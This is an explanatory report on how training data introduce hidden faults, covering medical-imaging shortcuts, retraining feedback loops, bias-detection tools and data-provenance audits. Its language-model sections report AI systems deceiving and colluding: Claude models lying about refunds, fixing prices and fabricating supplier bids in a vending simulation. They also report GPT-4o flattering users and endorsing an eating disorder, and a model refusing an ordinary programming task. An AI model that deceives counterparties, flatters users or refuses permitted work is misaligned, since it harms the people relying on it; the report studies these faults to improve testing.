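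Testing the model on another hospital's archive could easily miss this fault, because that hospital will have treated its patients with drains too. Zech and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts that reflect common medical practice, and suggest that such a model might fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain. A test there would need X-rays taken before treatment.

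The same paper examined two other models. One detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1 per cent of all fractures, but only 90.0 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. The other sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, with an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for worn joints. The labels partly explain the lower score, since only 60 per cent of worn joints were labelled abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not think this gap matters much to patients, a medical judgement that nobody could make from the scores alone.

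The team also tried to find the subgroups automatically, by clustering images that the model represented in similar ways. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of the low-error cluster. For the limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the subgroups. Even where clustering works, somebody must still look at the images and recognise what they have in common.

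The important subgroup is often a type of finding rather than a type of patient. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 study of breast X-rays, reports that models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern. This held after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Race and density were not significantly linked to missed abnormalities, so a check limited to demographic groups would have overlooked the problem.

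### Retraining on records that the model has shaped

A diagnostic model can create the same kind of feedback as the policing software, because its advice affects doctors' diagnoses and treatments, which enter the records used to retrain it. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such loops as "not yet observed in healthcare". Adam, Chang and colleagues have since published two papers on the subject, both cited in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024). Their 2020 paper links feedback loops in healthcare to models that get worse, and their 2022 paper concerns errors that grow when developers update a model in use.

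A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how errors could grow. Suppose that version $k$ of a model wrongly reports a disease in a share $f_k$ of healthy patients, and that doctors accept a share $t$ of these false alarms and record them as diagnoses. The next version learns the false diagnoses as if they were true, and also makes fresh mistakes on a share $e$ of healthy patients. If new records replace the old ones, then roughly

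$$f_{k+1} = e + t f_k,$$

which approaches $e/(1-t)$. With $e = 5$ per cent and $t = 0.5$, the rate of false alarms goes from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 per cent and eventually approaches 10. If doctors accept 80 per cent of the false alarms, it approaches 25.

The rate would appear to stay at about 5 per cent throughout when measured on held-out records, because those records contain the same false diagnoses. Only a comparison with an independent standard, such as a laboratory test that doctors order regardless of what the model reports, would reveal the real increase.

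Retraining can also go wrong when every record is accurate. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients with a certain sign die if untreated and 10 per cent if treated. A model flags these patients, doctors treat them, and the death rate in the new records is 10 per cent. A model retrained on those records may rate the sign as fairly low-risk and stop flagging it. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) cites an earlier study of feedback in medical data where treatment was the main reason that the patients' data changed. To correct for the treatment, a developer would need to know whether the model flagged each patient and what the doctor then did, but ordinary medical records may contain only what the doctor did.

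Better scores after retraining do not rule out a growing bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which covers image and language tasks rather than medicine, shows that retraining a model on data influenced by its own earlier outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. The paper derives upper limits on this amplification for models that stay well calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. In its experiments, models were often more stable when their outputs behaved like random samples from the data. By contrast, a model that always gives the most likely answer can turn a 60 to 40 split in its data into 100 to 0.

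### A tool for finding shortcuts in medical datasets

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed to check data for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* (ICT Health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, July 2026). G-AUDIT handles text and tables as well as medical images, while its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), was limited to images.

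The tool takes each recorded attribute $A$, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, and measures two things. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$,

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The tool adjusts this figure for chance. Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the input itself. The tool trains a model to predict $A$ from the image or text and, on examples held out from that training, calculates how much its predictions reveal about the true values. If the disease affects the image, the tool trains a separate predictor for each diagnosis. Otherwise a predictor could identify a cancer clinic just by recognising cancer.

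An attribute needs both properties to be a likely shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues first tried the tool on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with the labels reduced to benign and malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
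| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and size of an image have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which clinic or camera it came from. The original size was still detectable even though the team had resized every image to the same dimensions, much as Saleknia and Sabokrou found for web images.

To see what a utility as small as 0.05 could mean in practice, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and controlled how often it agreed with the diagnosis. They trained models on these images, then tested them with the mark reversed so that it always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had the same utility as the year or the image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2 compared with the ordinary test. This is a rough worst case, because a real clinic's images would seldom reverse the pattern completely.

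The second dataset contained 5,201 extracts from Johns Hopkins medical records, labelled according to whether doctors had used stigmatising language about the patient. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups unequally, since all the obstetric patients were women and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black.

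The third was a table of 34,386 intensive-care records for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. The use of a ventilator and of drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. These attributes may reflect a hospital's habits or be signs that a patient is very ill. The tool cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Drenkow and colleagues say that people with medical knowledge must decide whether an attribute is reasonable to use.

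The tool's main limit is that it can examine only recorded attributes. ICT Health describes a skin-cancer dataset in which one clinic regularly photographed lesions beside a ruler, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions another model that raised 40 per cent more false alarms when clinicians had drawn on the skin. Neither rulers nor skin markings were among the seven attributes in the ISIC test. Image size might have pointed to the clinic that used rulers, but someone who knew that clinic would still have had to think of the ruler as a possible cause.

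For the same reason, the tool could have found the chest drains only after someone had labelled them, as the radiologist did. Drenkow and colleagues go too far when they suggest that it would have found them automatically. The tool also scores attributes one at a time, so it could miss two that predict the diagnosis only in combination. The score of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not predict the diagnosis in this dataset. A model trained on few images of dark skin could still be less accurate on such images.

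### Looking for what nobody recorded

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents a method for finding subgroups when the records needed to define them are incomplete or missing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why the usual alternatives to such records fall short. Programs that flag unusual images catch extreme cases well but tend to miss slight differences in scanner settings. Clustering depends on the model's own representation of the images, and training encourages a model to ignore the kind of nuisance detail that the tester is looking for.

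*ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit, instead combines up to 12 detection methods. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the 12 methods raised false alarms, but requiring at least seven to agree eliminated them. The same rule would have missed the weakest shortcut in the tests, which only five methods detected.

Tests on outside data therefore remain necessary, and those data can come from a later period at the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 on its original test images to 0.67 on a second set from the same hospital, collected over a period that ended almost a year later. A provenance record that listed only the hospital would not have distinguished the two sets, though one that included dates might have.

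Most of these tests use stored images, and few devices have gone through a registered trial on new patients. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Researchers had evaluated only three by their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A device may have passed other outside tests without a registered trial, so these figures do not show that the rest are unreliable. But a prospective trial can include patients before treatment, while the archives that hid the problem with chest drains consisted mostly of patients already treated.

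## Reports from language models already in use

Independent researchers could trace faults in the medical systems because anyone can download the X-rays. Developers of commercial language models rarely publish their tuning data, so an outsider may see odd behaviour in a released model but usually can't find its source. The best-documented cases come from developers' own accounts and from models whose training data are public. These cases are valuable because they began with data that developers had chosen in order to improve a product, unlike the experiments with insecure code or number lists.

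### Claude Opus 4.7 and the vending business

Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. It starts with $500, bargains with suppliers by email, sets prices and manages stock, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. Claude Opus 4.7 earned a lot of money dishonestly. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post by Andon Labs, which built the simulation, Opus 4.7 and two other recent Claude models used tactics such as lying about refunds, forming price cartels and using their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

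In the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic wrote that the previous version, Opus 4.7, "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", meaning other parties that try to cheat or exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

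The company states this as a finding, but the word "contributed" leaves room for other causes. It says it made the discovery by monitoring and investigating how different training environments affect behaviour, but describes no experiment and gives no figures. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes one way to look for such problems. Other Claude models summarised several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from across much of the training, and researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts. Such a review could catch a model learning to bluff suppliers, though Anthropic doesn't say that this case was found that way.

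The behaviour of Opus 4.8 fits the explanation. Andon Labs found no deception in its runs. The model still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models did. The improvement may be shallower than it looks, because when Opus 4.8 refused an unethical action, its reason seemed to be the risk of penalties rather than ethics.

Leaving out the training also seems to have had a drawback. Anthropic reports these final balances at two settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

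| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's lower earnings to its being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs likewise reports that it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted prices about twice as high. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, also reports some backsliding on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and gives the missing training as the likely reason.

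But the two versions may differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't measure the effect of the removed training. Some of Opus 4.8's failures have no obvious connection to scams or bargaining. It often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of work with images.

The figures at maximum effort are also hard to compare, because Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its working memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. At high effort, Opus 4.8 used about as many tokens as Opus 4.7 at maximum. Comparing those two runs gives a fall from $10,937 to $5,787, or 47 per cent, so the size of the apparent drop depends heavily on which runs one compares.

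It is also unclear how much of the dishonesty this training explains. The earlier Opus 4.6 had behaved similarly, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it had the same training. The deception then partly returned in Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting lower prices. Anthropic gives no cause in its account of that test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other simulations Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. Despite its deception, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort.

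TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a vending simulation while fabricating supplier bids. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that it is the company's best-behaved model so far on its own automated audit, but the card has no section on the vending simulation. A developer who relied on the audit alone could easily miss a habit of bluffing suppliers.

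### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The usual name for such eagerness to please is sycophancy. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

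OpenAI's first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that statement "relatively thin". He was much happier with the longer statement of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that during reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for instance on whether it is correct, safe and likely to please users, and that the weight of each signal shapes the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its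 primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer two points higher. If one new signal gets 20 per cent of the weight and the primary signal keeps 80, the candid answer leads by

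$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4.$$

With both new signals at 20 per cent, the lead becomes

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2,$$

and training now favours flattery. Testing each change alone would not have found this. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the changes, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

The update had passed the usual checks. It generally scored well on prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update.

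That last result was much weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and the A/B test also counted users' ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test used new conversations, but its measures shared the bias of the training signal. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up by agreeing with people will do well on such a test, much as the camera rule did well on held-out photographs of ships.

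Before each release, experienced staff spend time talking to the new model. The only warning about this update came from some of them, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on its favourable figures over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

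No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This change made flattery more dangerous than it was when OpenAI designed its checks.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the fault clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. Testers' judgement could be enough to block one, even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI also planned an optional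 trial phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

### Faults from separate blocks of tuning data

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could inspect the data behind their reports, so readers had to trust each company's interpretation. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced a model's unintended behaviours to particular examples in public data. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. Every chunk also has accidental features, such as a style of wording, and the model can learn to use these as cues for when to apply the behaviour.

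To find such faults, the team built a program called SURF, which needs only the ability to send prompts to a model. A user describes a fault, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF then picks up to five features at random from a large list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The target model answers, and a judging model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature $a$ the weight

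$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt it has kept and $A_j$ is the set of features used to write it. Features that often lead to bad answers thus become more likely in the next round, which typically tries 360 new prompts.

The program found faults in every model tested, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." When a parent wrote about accidentally locking a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 mistook the message for a riddle and replied that the child was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task, apparently because it involved words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

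When the researchers reworded the 45 most successful prompts from each search in 20 ways without changing their substance, the average failure rate was usually still tens of per cent. But the exact cue can be hard to guess. Haiku answered no in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A tester who tried only the last wording would have missed the problem.

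The commercial developers keep their training data private, so Murray and colleagues could not trace those faults to it. They turned instead to Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 tuned by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published all of the roughly 940,000 examples it used for supervised fine-tuning. A second program, TURF, starts with a bad answer and describes the features that make it bad. It finds the 1,000 closest matches among the descriptions of answers in the training data, then counts the features that the corresponding prompts share. If a common feature also appears in the prompt that produced the bad answer, it is the suspected cue.

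Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded requests with code that nobody had asked for. Of the 1,000 matches for "provides extensive code examples", 831 had highly formal language in the prompt. The table shows this and other links the team found.

| Pattern in the tuning data | Behaviour of the tuned model |
|---|---|
| About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset | Gives code in answer to formally worded requests |
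| 220 examples saying that the Allen Institute made the model | Sometimes says that the institute made other companies' models |
| Several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13 | Refuses harmless questions about the phone |
| "I hope it is correct" in 93% of answers to two-part mathematics problems | Ends such answers with the same phrase |

The number of examples on a topic was a poor guide to their influence. The 220 examples about the model's maker were only about one in every 4,300 examples, so a reviewer who read a random sample of 1,000 would probably have seen none of them.

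A match between data and behaviour could still be a coincidence, so the researchers changed the data and trained models again. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 to push back when a user is wrong. Around 250 of the prompts asked when someone invented a thing they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correctly rejected the premise. But the tuned model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the false-premise questions reduced the error, as did adding similar questions with true premises. In all these versions, the model still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims.

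A fact-checker would have approved all 250 of those answers, but the data contained too few questions in the same form where the right response was to accept the premise. A reviewer can see this shortage only by comparing examples across the whole collection.

Such cues can also distort test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. Many answers in that dataset used a Python program for algebra that the finished model can't run. Even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model's answers appeared to use the program 50 per cent more often when researchers added LaTeX to problems from another set without changing their meaning. Its accuracy fell because the program's results were made up.

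Another test used 1,500 logic questions rewritten in the style of a dataset that had taught Tülu 3 to extract information from documents. Tülu 3 wrote 70 per cent less and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Qwen2, a model without that tuning, was barely affected, which suggests that Tülu 3's training data caused the drop, not harder questions.

The study covers only single questions and answers, not long conversations. Its tracing covers only supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened the learned habits in ways the team could not predict. The searches of commercial models mostly omitted the system prompts that developers use in practice. With Claude's published system prompts, the faults became much rarer but did not disappear. Omitting the system prompt therefore exaggerated the problem here, whereas in the number-list experiment it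 hid most of the learned preference for wolves.

### How the faults came to light

Routine measurement before release did not expose the fault in GPT-4o. Staff sensed it, and users then made it obvious. Finding the fault in Tülu 3 took a program designed to search for unwanted behaviour. The vending simulation did show Opus 4.7's dishonesty, but connecting it with one portion of the training was hard, and only the developer could make that connection.

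The missing tests differed too. OpenAI needed a measure of sycophancy that did not depend on users' approval. Tülu's developers would have needed tests that change the form of a question while keeping its meaning. For Opus 4.7, the most useful test would have compared two versions of the model, with and without the business training, and Anthropic reports no such comparison. (A later section covers methods of this kind.)

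In all three cases, whoever found the cause knew what had gone into the model and could separate the parts. OpenAI had a list of the changes in its update, Anthropic could distinguish its training environments, and Tülu's records showed which dataset each example came from. Without those records, Murray and colleagues could have seen that "elucidate" was associated with code, but not that most of the examples came from a single source. But records alone were not enough to prove the cause. Only the Tülu study retrained models on altered data, so its conclusions about cause are the firmest, although a model that calls a correct sum wrong matters less than one that encourages an eating disorder.

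### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These reports establish that ordinary tuning, by developers who meant no harm, can change behaviour in ways their tests miss. They can't establish how often this happens. Suppose developers release $N$ updates, a share $p$ of them have a serious side effect, and a share $d$ of those side effects become public with their causes. The expected number of published cases is

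$$R = N \times p \times d.$$

With invented figures of 200 updates and two published cases, the share of updates with such a fault, $p$, would be 2 per cent if half of all such faults became public, and 20 per cent if only one in twenty did. Outsiders don't know the number of updates, $N$, or the share of faults that become public, $d$.

The value of $d$ also varies with the kind of fault. OpenAI explained itself after public complaints, and Anthropic disclosed the problem with Opus 4.7 while explaining why the next model scored lower. A developer has much less reason to mention a fault that causes neither public complaints nor a drop in a published score, and such a fault may also go unnoticed.

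Developers also correct some faults before release and never describe them. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, check a draft of the alignment chapter in the Mythos 5 system card against internal discussions. The review, which Anthropic published and considers broadly reasonable, describes the chapter as fair but states that it "does not narrate every issue that was identified and addressed during development". The omitted cases would be especially useful for learning which data cause faults and which tests detect them.

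The percentages from SURF measure how well its search succeeded, not how often users meet a fault. In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 final prompts for Sonnet 4.5 produced one, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.5, but the program had spent many rounds looking for prompts that would fail. Murray and colleagues also drew their list of prompt features from Tülu 3's own data, which may have made the search better at finding some faults than others. To estimate how often updates introduce faults, researchers would need a list of updates chosen without regard to whether anything went wrong, access to the versions before and after each one, and the same tests for both.

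## Surveys of what is known about where training data come from

Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's faults to particular examples because its developers had published every tuning dataset and kept the datasets separate. Most people who download a dataset or a model get a much poorer record of where the data came from. Researchers have measured how poor these records are by tracing public datasets back to their sources and by scoring what companies disclose about their models.

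### Audits of public tuning datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of AI researchers and legal experts who trace popular datasets by hand. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 44 widely used collections containing 1,858 tuning datasets. Such datasets are often recompiled several times, and each new compiler may copy the examples without the information that came with them. The auditors therefore searched papers, code repositories and hosting sites for each dataset's original sources, its creators and its licence, which sets out how others may use it.

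About 70 per cent of the datasets had no stated licence on each of the three sites the auditors checked (Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code). The auditors reduced this to 31 per cent by searching for the licences themselves, so in more than half of these cases the information existed but was missing from the site.

The published version of the audit, *A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, reports error rates of more than 50 per cent, but most of these errors appear to be omissions. Hugging Face's entry differed from the auditors' finding for 1,203 datasets, or 65 per cent. For 894 of these, the site listed no licence where the auditors found one. For the other 309, or 17 per cent of all datasets audited, the site listed terms that the auditors' search contradicted or could not support.

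These errors matter most to people who rely on the licence labels. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use, the auditors confirmed that only 176 were. They found no licence for 164, and a licence restricted to non-commercial or academic use for 122. Contributors seem to have often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

A licence is not direct evidence about bias, but it is short, standardised and legally important. Since licences are so often missing, details such as how the examples were chosen are probably recorded even less often. The auditors had to read about 500 papers to find where the text originally came from, and the creators of 7 per cent of the datasets never identified the web pages they had used.

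*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit by the same group, extended the work to 3,916 datasets. Of the text datasets, 25 per cent had a non-commercial licence, but datasets holding 99.8 per cent of the text had at least one source with such a restriction. Often that source was a model whose owner forbids using its output to build competing models.

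The 2024 audit also found that text written by models was growing faster than any other kind. The most common teacher model, used for 15 per cent of these synthetic datasets, was "ChatGPT, version unspecified". OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times, so a developer could not tell from this record which base model the teacher used or what traits it had.

### Languages and regions

Mahari and colleagues measured how well the tuning datasets cover the languages of each country. For country $k$ the score is

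$$S_k = \sum_{l} \Big( p_{kl} \sum_{i} w_{li} \Big),$$

where $p_{kl}$ is the share of people in the country who speak language $l$, and $w_{li}$ is 1 if dataset $i$ contains that language and 0 if it does not. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, while much of Asia, Africa and South America scored very low.

The score can overstate how well a country is represented. If half its people speak English as a second language, every English dataset adds half a point, even if nobody in the country wrote any of the text. Mahari and colleagues found that text in the languages of poorer countries almost always came from North American or European creators and websites. In MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024), Mahari gives the example of a Turkish dataset made mostly by people in the United States and China, which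 might contain nothing culturally significant to Turkey. A record that listed only the dataset's language would not show this.

By 2024 the public datasets covered 608 languages, but Longpre and colleagues found no significant improvement since 2013 in how evenly the data were spread across languages and regions. Organisations in North America and Europe had created 93 per cent of the text, while those in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2 per cent of the text, speech or video. These figures suggest which users a tester should check separately, although they describe only the supply of data and do not prove that any one model is biased.

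### Why records go missing

In 2021 Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published a study based on interviews with 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses, such as health care, in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They used the term "data cascade" for a problem in the data that causes growing harm later in a project, often long after the problem was easy to fix. Ninety-two per cent of the interviewees had experienced at least one.

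The causes included too little knowledge of the field, changes in the physical conditions under which sensors and cameras worked, poor documentation when data passed between organisations, and employers and journals that rewarded work on models far more than work on data. The 92 per cent is a share of people, some of whom had worked on many projects, so it is not the share of projects that fail in this way.

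Mahari and colleagues add two reasons specific to large language models. Crediting the thousands of sources a developer uses takes a lot of work, and naming them may attract a copyright lawsuit.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses each year what AI companies publish about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

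The drop since 2024 partly reflects changes to the index. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, and the team made several of the older ones stricter. Six of the 13 companies also did not submit a report, so the team searched for their disclosures itself. But some companies did stop publishing information that they gave in earlier years.

Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model. Twenty are about data, including the sources of synthetic data, the instructions given to paid writers and the methods of filtering. The rest are mostly about computing. Companies averaged 9.2 out of 34. IBM scored all 34, Midjourney and Mistral scored none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may be more likely to ask for this information, but its score shows that a company can disclose it and stay in business.

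Even if a company got full marks on the index, readers might not be able to find a hidden bias. The index covers only the five largest sources of each type of data, and Tülu 3's 220 examples about its maker would be far too few to appear. It also measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is correct. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with its tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorised answers.

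Downloads of publicly available models have also shifted towards those with undisclosed training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Because the measure counts downloads, a few very popular models with undisclosed data could account for much of the fall.

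### Which parts of a datasheet would expose a bias

A datasheet is a standard document that describes how a dataset was made. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, basing them loosely on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with components. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief*, a datasheet covers the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance.

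The parts on composition, collection and processing are the most likely to reveal a hidden bias. The table shows entries from which developers could have learned of the faults described in earlier sections.

| Part of the datasheet | Useful entry | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Pneumonia rate at each hospital | A model ranked patients by hospital |
| Collection | Scanner used by each department | A network could tell the wards from the emergency department |
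| Processing: cleaning | Removal of all examples with invalid tool calls | Composer made more invalid calls |
| Processing: labelling | "Possible pneumonia" counted as pneumonia | Labels differed between hospitals |

A useful datasheet would break down the labels by source. A datasheet for the invented ship photographs might correctly state that 1,100 came from camera A and 900 from camera B, and that half of the 2,000 show military ships. Only a count of each ship type by camera would show that all 1,000 photographs of military ships came from camera A.

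Even a detailed datasheet contains only what its writer thought to include, so one for the NIH collection would probably have left out the chest drains.

Datasheets are also hard to combine, because each describes one dataset and a developer may train on hundreds. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that automatically produces a "data provenance card", a structured summary of all the datasets in a mix. The card lists sources, creators, licences, languages and tasks, and links to the original documents. It would quickly show that a mix contained no Turkish, but it has no field for discarded examples.

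### Data inherited from another model

A developer who tunes an existing model inherits the effects of the data behind it. The tuned model's full data history, or lineage, includes its tuning data, the data behind its base model, and the data behind any teacher model that generated examples for it. The base and teacher models may each have a base model and teachers of their own.

Complete records are rare even when most developers are careful, because every link in a model's lineage must be documented. Suppose that a model has four links in its lineage and that developers document each link with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that the whole history is on record is then $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent.

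Tülu 3 and Olmo show how such gaps arise. Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not released. Olmo's base training data are public, but its teacher models included some made by Alibaba and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues describe both companies and Meta as relatively opaque, with an average score of 30.

Model lineages seem to be getting longer. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries that tune, compress or repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the developer with the most downloads was an intermediary, a community group that distributes compressed versions of other developers' models. A user who knows only who supplied a model may therefore know little about the data used to train it.

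*Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that a model's country-of-origin label can hide the models it depends on and the behaviour it has inherited from them. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers worry about this. But the earlier experiments, in which models trained on different documents were then tuned identically, independently support the basic point.

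### Checking from outside whether a model used a dataset

When a developer won't disclose its data, an outsider can sometimes look for traces of a dataset in the model's output. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Distribution Provenance Audit, a method for the owner of a private dataset who suspects that somebody has tuned a model on it. The owner needs only the dataset and the ability to send prompts to the model.

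The program first collects text that reflects the model's tuning. It starts with blank or very general prompts, because prompts about medicine would make almost any model sound medical. It then converts some of the answers into numbers, changes the numbers slightly, converts them back into text and uses the results as new prompts. It repeats this until it has about 2,000 answers.

The program then compares these answers with 2,000 of the owner's examples. It gives each word $w$ in a dataset $D$ a relevance score,

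$$r(w) = \sqrt{f_D(w)}\,\log\frac{f_D(w)}{f_L(w)},$$

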